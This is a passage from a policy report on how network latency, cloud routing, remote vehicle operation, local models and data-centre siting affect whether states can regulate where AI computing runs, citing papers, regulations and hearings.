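In all these systems, a single site computes the whole answer. Other researchers split the computation of one answer between sites, which would complicate any rule that depends on where the processing happens.

One way to split inference between regions is to read the prompt in one data centre and write the answer in another. This requires sending the KV cache between them, which is very large for many models. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *PipeAxes* that the cache for a 32,000-token prompt would take 103 to 275 seconds to send over a 250-megabit-per-second line. Some newer models need far less memory for the same text. In Moonshot AI's model, the cache for such a prompt is about 700 megabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can carry in 0.06 seconds. The cache is sent only once per request, so distance delays the start of the answer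 but not the later tokens.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* applies this to 32 fast chips that process the longer half of the prompts and 64 slower chips that process the rest and generate all the answers. Together they would handle 54 per cent more requests than 96 of the slower chips, or about 15 per cent more for the same money, and would use only 13 per cent of the line's capacity. These figures were calculated from measured speeds, and live traffic could be less orderly.

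A second way is to divide the model itself. Tensor parallelism, which Meta keeps inside one zone of a building for training, works just as badly over long distances for inference, because the chips must exchange results twice in every layer. Guo and colleagues calculate that these exchanges alone would take 2.2 to 3.8 seconds per token for models with 36 to 64 layers if the round trip took 30 ms, which corresponds to about 2,000 km by the formula.

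Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication. Each site holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next site. PipeAxes compresses these results to less than a seventh of their original size and splits long requests into pieces so that short ones can run in between. In a test with a four-stage pipeline, it completed requests on time at 23 times the rate of an earlier method. The test used a network artificially slowed to imitate distance, with round trips of at most 30 ms.

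When a model is split across sites, distance delays every token, because each one has to pass through all the sites before the next can start. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports that a model split over ordinary computers generated 21.6 tokens a second on a local network. The rate fell to 4.8 with an added delay of 50 ms per hop, and to 2.8 with 100 ms. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the network accounted for 64 per cent of the time per token when a model was divided between a local machine and a cloud server. Better software and a closer server raised the speed from 1.4 tokens a second to between 13 and 17.

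Weak hardware can cause more delay than the network. In *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) split a model with 176 billion parameters over servers of unequal power, with simulated round trips of 100 ms between groups. They cut the time per token by 60 to 80 per cent compared with PETALS, the leading system of this kind, by placing the layers better and reserving enough memory for several users at once. Each token still took one to two seconds, of which a transfer between groups accounted for only about 0.12 seconds. The chatbot in the waiting-time experiment by Tan and colleagues was much faster, at 25 tokens a second.

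Speculative decoding reduces the number of trips. A small "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Martin and Dogar built WANSpec to run the draft model in another region, where chips too weak for the large model may be idle. While new predictions are in transit, the large model checks earlier ones, which hides some of the delay. If a prediction is wrong, the main site drafts tokens locally until the remote site catches up.

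In tests with real models in two eastern US regions about 15 ms apart, WANSpec moved roughly half of the drafting away from the main site and slightly shortened the time per answer. Most of the benefit disappeared between Virginia and Oregon, where the round trip took 70 ms. In simulations, WANSpec could still move a fifth of the drafting at 40 ms, which would cover many pairs of European regions but not pairs separated by an ocean. The large model, which does most of the computing, stays at the main site.

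Splitting a model across several countries would not necessarily weaken their governments' control over it. Every token needs every stage of a pipeline, so if there are no spare copies, any host state can stop the whole service by switching off its part. In Google DeepMind's decentralised training method, by contrast, the other sites keep training when one fails. WANSpec's main site can likewise run without the remote one.

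### What providers sell, and the price of staying in one place

Rerouting whole requests is already an ordinary commercial product. AWS had long let customers spread requests within the United States, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region, and in September 2025 it added worldwide routing for one of Anthropic's models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes worldwide routing as a way to increase throughput and handle bursts of traffic. AWS's *Cross-region inference for knowledge bases with structured data store* announced that from May 10, 2026, Bedrock would automatically choose the best region within the customer's geography for a service that answers questions from the customer's structured data.

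Microsoft's Azure Foundry, OpenAI and Cloudflare offer similar routing options, according to *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026). Li and Du's own system can also send the same task to several copies of a model in different places at once, in case one is slow or fails. Their reasons include damaged cables in the Red Sea and overheating at a Microsoft site in Europe. *Global inference routing*, from the smaller cloud company Gcore, describes a router that, like GORGO, weighs stored text, distance and load.

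Customers who need to keep processing in a particular place can choose a geography, but it may cover more countries than they expect. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to chaosreload, the EU option covers regions in six countries, so it may send a French company's prompts to five other countries. The Japanese option covers only Tokyo and Osaka, and the Australian one only Sydney and Melbourne. AWS also warns that cross-region routing can use regions that the customer has not switched on.

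AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that the system labels the destination of a worldwide request "unspecified" instead of naming a region, so an existing rule that forbids Oregon by name does not stop worldwide routing from using Oregon. To block worldwide routing for all its staff, a company has to forbid the "unspecified" label or remove one of the three permissions that such routing needs. Both methods control only where the computing happens, and AWS remains subject to legal orders from the United States.

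Customers who keep inference within one geography do not get the discount of about 10 per cent for worldwide routing. AWS sets its prices by the region where the request starts, so customers do not save more when the request runs in a cheaper region.

Restricting where inference runs may also reduce the customer's capacity. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* says that routing within a geography provides more throughput than a single region, and AWS recommends worldwide routing for still more. A customer who allows only one region, the strictest setting, is therefore most exposed to a local queue like London's.

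For some customers, having fewer models to choose from matters most. Pegasus 1.2, a model that analyses video, was available in seven AWS regions until December 2025, when worldwide routing added 23 more (AWS, 2025). AWS extended in-geography routing to all its EU regions at the same time, so customers there could use the model without their data leaving the EU. Singapore had no such option for either model in the April 2026 test, so a company there that refused worldwide routing would have had to call the models from another country or do without them.

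In-geography routing was more expensive in Frankfurt, Tokyo and Sydney, but it was also faster. A bank that pays the extra 10 per cent to keep its chatbot in the EU for legal reasons may therefore get faster answers, which would give it less reason to move the chatbot elsewhere if the law changed.

For chat, document processing and other text inference, these measurements support the first premise of the escape argument, that physics lets some workloads run abroad. An extra 0.2 to 0.4 seconds is small compared with the several seconds an answer takes. That delay would be too long for the speech model, which has only 0.01 seconds to spare, and splitting the work of a single answer between continents is still slow. AWS reroutes requests to find free chips, and its customers accept this for capacity and a discount, so the practice is not evidence that firms would move work to avoid a rule. It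 also does not show that a rerouted request escapes the law.

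## Vehicles, robots and devices that compute on the spot

A car at 80 km/h travels more than seven metres in a third of a second, a delay that hardly matters to someone reading a chatbot's answer. Most experiments on how much delay a moving machine can tolerate have a person steer a vehicle or surgical robot over a video link. An AI in a distant data centre would depend on the same kind of link but might react faster than a person, so the experiments give only a rough idea of how far away the data centre could be.

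### Experiments on remote driving and remote surgery

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people driving a mobile robot remotely slowed down to keep control as the delay grew. Beyond about 400 ms they slowed no further, but their accuracy kept getting worse. The 400 ms figure is approximate because it rests on finding no significant difference in speed between delays of 400 and 500 ms.

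Much of the delay can come from the vehicle. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a vehicle took up to 750 ms to carry out steering commands, mainly because of its steering system. The researchers considered it safe at speeds below 20 km/h. Moving the remote driver closer would have done little to raise that limit.

*Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* reports an experiment in which 34 people performed four tasks with a surgical robot at delays of 0, 70, 100, 150, 200 and 300 ms. Some had no surgical experience and others had already operated with robots. They took longer at 70 ms than with no delay. Times at 70 and 100 ms did not differ significantly, but longer delays slowed people further. The study sets the acceptable limit at 100 ms because, up to that delay, people experienced in robotic surgery did at least as well as less experienced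 people with no delay. This standard is lenient, since a patient would presumably prefer an expert operating in the same room.

Older experiments found much higher limits. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* reviews one in which a surgeon in Baltimore performed tasks in Singapore, 9,000 miles away, and found delays below 700 ms acceptable. Another, between London, Ontario, and Halifax, found no pronounced effect below 400 ms and put the maximum at about 600 ms. The 34-person study suggests that the limits differ because earlier tests used static conditions, and delay may do more harm when things move. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask whether current clinical claims are too optimistic.

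With a limit of 600 or 700 ms, the surgeon could be anywhere on Earth. With a limit of 100 ms, the distance formula allows about 6,700 km if the limit covers the network alone, but much less if it also covers the cameras and screens. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* reports a trial that connected hospitals 150 km apart over commercial lines. The network delay was 4 to 10 ms, but 92 to 95 ms passed between the camera capturing an image and the screen showing it. Cameras and screens that slow would leave about 10 ms for the network, which allows roughly 700 km.

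### Why the computer travels with the machine

A lost connection can be more dangerous than a slow one. A remote driver can allow for a steady delay by slowing down, but cannot steer when the video freezes. At 80 km/h, a car travels 67 metres during a three-second gap with nobody in control. Moving the data centre closer does not prevent such gaps, because many occur in the radio link to the car, for instance in a tunnel.

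Germany has had general rules for remote driving on public roads since December 2025, in the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), which expires in November 2030. If the link to the remote driver fails, the car itself must detect this and stop without endangering anyone. It also needs a separate emergency braking system. Even a remotely driven car must therefore carry a computer that can take over.

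Companies that run driverless vehicles go further and have on-board computers do all the driving. Aurora (2026), a US driverless-truck company, told the Senate that its remote staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it. If nobody answers a truck's request for advice, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, also keeps its on-board system in control at all times.

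Stopping can also cause problems when many vehicles do it at once. During a San Francisco blackout that disabled the traffic signals, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked intersections, as Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

Factory robots raise the same problem over shorter distances. A control loop that can tolerate 5 ms of delay could in theory run 330 km away, but a robot arm that gets one instruction late may ruin a part or hit a worker, so manufacturers have good reason to keep the controller beside the robot.

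Armed forces must also expect an enemy to attack the communications link. Heavy jamming in the war in Ukraine has led both sides to fit some drones with software that can follow a target after the radio fails. Jamming is also a common way to stop a hostile drone without shooting it down, but it works less well on a drone that does its own computing. Such a drone may therefore be very hard for a state to control, even when the drone and its computer are inside that state's territory.

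### Control through the licence and the road

A civilian car with an on-board computer is much easier to regulate, because it needs the state's permission to use the road. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (California Department of Motor Vehicles) bans driving in autonomous mode on public roads without a permit. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a company applying for a permit must submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and show that it can pay damages. A car or light van must also complete at least 100,000 test miles before it can make commercial trips without a driver.

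The DMV can revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. It can also limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026). Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Police can send the company a notice when a car breaks a traffic rule.

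None of these powers depends on where the computing happens. If a company moved part of its software to a server in Nevada or Singapore, its cars would still need a Californian permit. To escape the rules, it would have to take its cars off Californian roads and give up its business there. The powers may still be weak in practice. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", and Covington expects challenges from the Teamsters union and from politicians who want to overturn the rules.

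A state can also make access to a vehicle's software a condition of permission to use the road. Germany's Federal Ministry of Transport requires the keeper of a remotely driven car to give the federal vehicle authority access to software and algorithms on request. The authority must withdraw the car's permit if the keeper withholds important data. It can examine the software without another government's help, even if the software contains a model trained abroad.

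Aviation authorities can similarly regulate civil drones because they need access to airspace, and labour inspectors can visit factories. Military machines largely fall outside these rules. The German regulation exempts the armed forces and the police where their official duties require it, so the state has to control their vehicles through the chain of command.

### Where the remote operator may sit

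Germany requires both the remote driver and the control equipment to be physically in the country. It also sets a limit of 0.2 seconds on the total time for video to reach the driver and a command to reach the car. If the delay is longer, the driver must slow down until the car travels no farther during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at the original speed. At a delay of 0.25 seconds, a car going 80 km/h, the highest speed allowed, must slow to 64 km/h.

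The delay limit alone would allow the driver to work from outside Germany. If the cameras, radio and screens took half of the 0.2 seconds, the distance formula would still allow the driver to be about 6,700 km away, which is enough to reach New York from Berlin. The location rule is therefore a separate legal choice. It lets German police question the driver or check the breath test that every remote driver must take before work.

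California has no such location rule. It distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice but does not drive it. Its rules for both apply to test vehicles and, under the *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* (California DMV), to commercial vehicles.

| | Germany: remote drivers | California: remote drivers | California: remote assistants |
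|---|---|---|---|
| Location | In Germany | No rule | No rule |
| Delay | 0.2 seconds, or a lower speed | No limit | No limit, but the safety case must state the average and maximum |
| Licence | EU, EEA or Swiss, held for three years | Valid licence held for three years, and a DMV permit | Valid licence |
| If the link fails | The car must stop itself safely | The company must describe its safeguards | The company must describe its safeguards |

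San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), objected to a draft of these rules because the draft set no limit on delay and dropped a requirement that remote drivers be in California. In comments developed with the city's police and fire departments, the agency asked how officers would interview a driver overseas or check whether the driver was sober. The final rules require remote drivers and assistants to obey police commands during a traffic stop, but that requirement does not give officers a way to check sobriety.

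### Waymo's helpers in the Philippines

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, confirmed at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said, "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Senator Ed Markey said that having people overseas influence American vehicles was a safety issue. Waymo later told him that it had never used remote driving on US roads, although staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

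The day before the hearing, Markey wrote to seven companies to ask about their remote assistants, and his office reported the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Only Waymo had assistants abroad. They made up half of its remote workforce and needed a local driving licence but not a US one. Their average one-way delay was 250 ms, compared with 150 ms for Waymo's assistants in the United States.

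Waymo argued that network infrastructure matters more than distance, and Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures undermine this. Both have a point. The Philippines is about 11,000 km from San Francisco, which adds roughly 80 ms each way by the distance formula and could explain most of the 100 ms difference. But at Motional, which has no assistants abroad, information took 300 ms to travel from the car to the assistant, longer than Waymo's average for the Philippines. May Mobility's worst case, from a single centre in Michigan, was 500 ms.

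Driving a Waymo car remotely from the Philippines would break the German limit, since the one-way delay of 250 ms is already longer than Germany allows for the round trip. The same delay may be harmless if the remote worker only gives the car advice. A car that has stopped at an unusual road closure can wait a second for an answer while its own computer monitors the traffic. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that defines how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

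Bad advice from a remote assistant can cause harm even when it arrives quickly. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether delay or the lack of a US licence contributed, but does not claim to know.

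California can hold Waymo responsible for what its assistants in Manila do, even though the state cannot send an officer there to test them for alcohol. Waymo must use only trained and licensed assistants, keep records of their training, and remove anyone who no longer qualifies. If it refuses, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit without help from the Philippine government. The Philippine government also gains some power over the service, because it could close the centre and deprive Waymo of half its assistants. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for delay and for where assistants are located, which could reduce that risk.

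### A model on a private laptop

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run it without an internet connection. When they do, no company sees the prompts or keeps a log, and all the computing takes place inside the user's country.

The size of model that a device can run depends mainly on the device's memory. Hobbyists often compress weights to four bits each, or half a byte per parameter. A model with eight billion parameters then needs about 4 gigabytes, and one with 72 billion, like Covenant-72B, needs about 36. A top-end laptop in 2026 has 128 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold either model and still have room for a long conversation. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 336 gigabytes, which is too much for a laptop but possible for a large workstation or several linked machines.

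Speed depends on how fast the chip can read that memory, because in a conventional model the chip has to read all the weights to produce each token. The fastest laptops read a little over 500 gigabytes a second, so a 72-billion-parameter model could generate at most about 14 tokens a second, which is still faster than most people read. The limit for an 8-billion-parameter model would be more than 100. Models that use only part of their weights for each token run faster than conventional models of the same size.

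In practice, a state usually finds out that someone is running a model on a laptop only when the results appear elsewhere, for example in a fraud. Nobody needs a permit to run a model at home, and the laptop uses no more electricity than it would for a video game. Once police know about it, enforcement should be easier than in any other case, because the laptop and its user are both in the territory. Police with a warrant can seize the laptop and arrest the user without another state's help. The state can also act against whoever publishes or hosts the weights, but this does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded.

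California knows more about Waymo's remote assistants in the Philippines than about a model running on a laptop in Oakland. Waymo has to describe its remote operations to the DMV to keep its cars on the road, whereas the laptop's owner does not have to report the model to anyone. A state can sometimes regulate a workload outside its territory if the workload serves a machine that needs the state's permission, but it cannot regulate a workload inside its territory that it cannot find.

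## Where AI data centres are built, and the part played by electricity

A large data centre is much easier to find than a laptop because it covers a big plot of land, can draw as much electricity as a city and needs permits before construction begins. Researchers have mapped many of the world's AI data centres using cloud companies' websites, news reports and satellite images. These maps show roughly which governments have AI data centres in their territory.

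### Counting the sites

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) contains the first map of this kind. The researchers listed every cloud region that six large American and Chinese companies offered in October 2023 and checked which Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They treated the newer A100 and H100 as suitable for training, and the V100 of 2017 as suitable mainly for inference. Seventeen countries had chips for training, 13 had chips only for inference, and the rest of the world had none from these companies. The United States had eight of the nine regions with the H100, then the most powerful of these chips, and the Netherlands had the other.

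The same researchers repeated the count in their 2025 paper *AI Compute Sovereignty*, adding three European companies. The table compares the new results, as reported by ITPro, with those of the first count.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Regions with AI chips in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips in China | 27 | 22 |
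| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries equipped for training | 17 | 24 |
| Countries equipped only for inference | 13 | 9 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. Argentina, Chile and Peru had AI chips in the first count, but Brazil was the only South American country with any in the second. It seems more likely that the researchers stopped counting the oldest chips than that the other three countries no longer had any.

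Lehdonvirta, Hawkins and their colleagues argue that a government with training chips on its territory could demand an audit of a company's algorithms and data before training starts. If it had only inference chips, it could still decide which systems may run there. But on the 2025 figures, a developer who objected to one country's audit would have 23 other countries to choose from.

The real choice is narrower, because some of those countries may have very few chips. The main limitation of the method, according to OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, is that it records the types of chip in each region but not how many there are. Cloud companies treat the numbers as highly confidential. The censuses also leave out private clusters and government supercomputers. The 2023 count recorded no AI chips in Finland, although the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani has 11,912 graphics processors.

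According to the 2025 census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI cloud regions run by their own companies. Richardson and colleagues examined who operates data centres by searching public sources on 193 countries for projects outside the United States. They found 775, existing or planned, worth a combined $360 billion. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment value, and the US government might have a claim over those sites too. Among projects that their backers described as being for AI, the US share of value was 56 per cent.

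Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value. Leaving out those projects raises the US share to about 75 per cent. The data end in 2024 and cover China poorly. The researchers also use money as a stand-in for computing power, although the same sum buys more in some countries than in others.

Neither method gives much information about the very largest sites, which Epoch AI tracks with satellite images, permits and company statements. By late November 2026 its database covered 99 AI data centres, with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other equipment. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that they held 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The table lists the five largest sites by electrical power and gives their computing power as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

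| Site | Owner | Power for computing, megawatts | Equivalent number of H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (for Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The 2025 census covered nine companies but not SpaceXAI, Oracle or Meta, so it misses three of the world's five largest known AI sites. All five are in the United States. A site's computing power depends on its chips as well as its electricity supply. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has up to 286 megawatts, nearly a quarter of the power of Colossus 2. But Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put its computing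 power at about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, because Huawei's chips do less computation per unit of electricity.

### What companies look for in a site

Being close to customers matters a lot to some data centre companies and very little to others. Fang and Greenstein, in *Where the Cloud Rests*, compared two kinds of US data centre in 2018 and 2019. Data centres that rent space to other firms were clustered in cities, where land is expensive but customers are nearby. Cloud providers concentrated their data centres in a few places, mostly with low population density, and the researchers saw little sign that these providers would spread out.

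The AI boom has pushed new data centres further into the countryside. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, matched more than 5,000 existing and announced US data centres to local census data. Those that opened between 2010 and 2023 were in areas with an average of 1,534 people per square kilometre. The average fell to 610 for sites that opened in 2024 and 2025, and to 383 for those planned for 2026 to 2030. Over the same period, the average new data centre grew from 21 megawatts to around 100. A data centre that large needs a lot of land and a contract for a lot of electricity, and both are hard to get in a city.

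Local constraints can push growth elsewhere. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets* (2026) reports that they have caused Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore, which once paused new data centres, to slip down the rankings. In Texas, the capacity of the biggest cloud and internet companies grew by 71 per cent in a year, compared with 36 per cent worldwide. Habit and nationality also influence where these companies build, since 62 per cent of them have their headquarters in the United States.

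The effect of tax on location is harder to assess. Most US states offer tax breaks for data centres, so a company may choose among those states for other reasons.

The rules that stop or delay data centre projects are often not about AI. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks at 12 per cent of the projects they studied, most often because of politics or regulation in the host country, or a shortage of money, energy, staff or chips. The rate was 27 per cent in Ireland and 25 per cent in the Netherlands, where the cause was consistently environmental regulation, which applies to a data centre whatever it computes. Richardson and colleagues point out that these rates may mislead, because companies may not try to build in countries with unreliable grids.

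### Are training sites farther from cities?

 

Training has no users waiting for a response, so one might expect training sites to be in remote places and inference sites near cities. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts from policy, research and cloud companies, and some described a similar pattern between countries. They said developers could send training jobs to US regions without losing much performance, so cloud companies kept their best chips in a few places. Voice assistants and similar services worked better with servers near their users, which would explain why the older chips were spread more evenly around the world. These accounts compare countries, so they provide little evidence about how far the sites are from cities.

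No dataset here shows whether training and inference sites are placed differently within a country. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues do not separate training from inference, and the sites in Epoch AI's database may do both. Two of the five largest are in or near big cities, Memphis and Atlanta. By the distance formula, moving a server from a city centre to a field 200 km away adds only 3 ms to each exchange, so companies have hardly more reason to pay city land prices for chatbot servers than for training servers. The evidence supports the simpler claim that very large sites are built where there is space and power, whether they are used for training or inference.

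### Electricity and the wait for a connection

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected about 1,000 TWh for 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment limit this growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and the agency does not expect all of them to go ahead.

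Grid connections are slow because transmission lines take longer to build than data centres. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) say in *Moving bits instead of watts* that a large data centre takes one to two years to build and a new transmission line takes four to eight. They put the wait for a connection at five to seven years in Northern Virginia and cite reports of more than a decade in the United Kingdom.

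They propose building data centres where electricity is plentiful and sending the computing there over fibre. They tested this in a model that places future data centres around the world at the lowest cost, within limits on energy, water, fibre, land and finance. In the model, 5 per cent of computing stays local, for uses such as robot control, and a quarter of AI work can run anywhere. Other work must fit within 100 ms, including 5 ms of processing, which under the model's assumptions allows a distance of about 7,900 km. With data centres placed this way, more than 95 per cent of the capacity that would otherwise be waiting for a connection could start up in 2030. The preferred locations were Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula.

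This is good evidence that delay does not have to keep most AI computing near the cities that use it, but weaker evidence about what companies will do. The model leaves out data rules and export controls on chips. The projected saving of 44 to 47 per cent applies to construction and excludes servers and chips, which are usually the largest expense. Denmark and Finland, which are in one of the preferred regions, already have more planned projects than their grids can support.

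Very large sites also need a large national grid. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that 30 gigawatts of data centres would equal about 5 per cent of the average load on the US grid, but 90 per cent of the UK's. Location within a grid matters too. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models the effect of adding 5 gigawatts of data centres at different places in Texas without new infrastructure. At Houston, Austin and two other locations, between 0.025 and 0.14 TWh of demand per season would go unmet. The shortfall would be 5.6 TWh at Abilene, where Oracle runs its site for OpenAI, and 18.7 TWh at Childress. New power lines, together with new generation and storage, would remove the shortfall everywhere.

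### Grid connections and planning consent as regulatory tools

A new data centre usually needs a grid connection and planning consent. The host state can refuse either without another government's help, so these powers meet the strict test of what a state can regulate.

To get a connection, a developer asks the grid operator for a certain amount of power. The operator works out whether its lines and the available power stations can supply that much, then offers a connection, puts the project in a queue or asks the developer to pay for new equipment.

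Ireland has made this technical check a policy. In 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to consider whether each proposed data centre would be in an area short of grid capacity, would have its own generators, and could cut its demand on request. In December 2025 the regulator added requirements that new data centres provide generation or storage to match the power they request, and in time cover 80 per cent of their annual use with additional Irish renewable electricity.

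The renewable energy condition has little to do with whether the local lines can carry the load. A government could in principle attach conditions about AI in the same way, such as a duty to admit inspectors or to report large training runs. Norway already requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their workloads, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note, but it does so under a general rule, not as a condition of grid connection.

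A company can reduce the grid operator's control over it by generating its own electricity. In the Texas model, new gas plants at the data centres supplied all six 5-gigawatt projects without any new transmission lines. Those plants would still need fuel and permits, so the company would depend on other authorities instead.

Local governments often decide whether to grant planning consent, and many US voters want them to withhold it. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026), citing a CNBC count, reports that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states on November 3, 2026. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

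State governments have been more divided. In spring 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on new data centres (Fortune, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a $550 million project at a closed paper mill, but she signed a separate law barring state tax incentives for data centres.

Local bans can protect a town's land and water, but they may do little to limit its electricity bills. In the Texas model, adding 5 gigawatts of data centre demand raised average wholesale prices across the system by $4.10 to $4.60 per megawatt-hour wherever the data centres were, as long as generation and power lines expanded together. A town that rejects a data centre may therefore still pay more for electricity if the company builds elsewhere on the same grid.

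None of this gives a town council any say over which models a data centre trains. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also warn that the small rural communities where companies now want to build may lack the lawyers and planners to negotiate good terms. A national government that wants to set conditions on AI will probably have to write them itself.

### How bargaining power changes after construction

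Before a data centre is built, the company can choose another country, so the host has to offer terms that the company will accept. After construction, the company has spent the money and can no longer leave cheaply, so the terms that attracted it grow weaker. Economists who studied foreign-owned mines and oil wells called this the "obsolescing bargain".

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt of total power. At that rate, a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. If the owner has to recover the money over five years, each idle gigawatt loses them about $16 million a day. An owner would therefore accept a lot of inconvenient regulation before abandoning such a site.

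Even before construction, a company's threat to build elsewhere may be weaker than it sounds. If all announced US data centres opened on time, they would use 2,086 TWh in 2030, about twice what the IEA expects data centres to use worldwide, so companies announce far more than they will build. A country with spare electricity and short waits for grid connections is also hard to replace while other grids lack capacity. The United Kingdom has less bargaining power because its waits are long.

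A government has more control over a data centre than over any particular workload inside it, because the company can move workloads abroad but can't move the building. If a host country required its inspectors to examine every large training run, the company could train its next model at a foreign site and use the local one to answer chatbot questions. The host would keep the tax revenue and the staff but could no longer inspect the training. To make this switch, the company would need enough free chips elsewhere, which are scarce, or would have to ship its own.

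### Data centres in orbit and at sea

Some companies want to avoid crowded grids by putting data centres in space or at sea. Uko (2026) reports in *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* that SpaceX aims to produce satellites with a gigawatt of AI computing power a year by late 2027. Panthalassa has raised $250 million for wave-powered data centres in the Pacific, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*. States still have legal authority in both places. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and each state must authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space. SpaceX's satellites would presumably come under US control, and other governments would have no practical way to inspect them. At sea, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states jurisdiction over commercial installations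 up to 200 nautical miles out. Beyond that, a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, but it is unclear whether a floating data centre counts as a ship. If it does, its owner could register it in a country with lax rules, as many shipowners do, but would still need chips, and paying customers on land.

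## Computing that moved after bans, pauses and attacks

In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining, and by the end of June more than a third of the world's mining capacity had stopped. Mining can run almost anywhere, so the ban shows how computing moves when its owners cannot legally stay. Two other cases involve ordinary data centres. Singapore paused new construction in 2019, and Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

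### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The first to find an answer adds the next block of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. The hashrate, the number of guesses per second, measures a miner's computing power. Miners together find a block about every ten minutes, so an extra delay of 0.3 seconds gives rivals only about a 0.05 per cent chance of finding a block first, and cheap electricity matters far more than avoiding that delay.

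Chinese bitcoin miners were already moving their machines every year to get cheap electricity. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) describes an annual migration from Xinjiang, where they mostly used coal power, to Sichuan, where hydropower is cheap in the rainy season. During the 2020 wet season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent.

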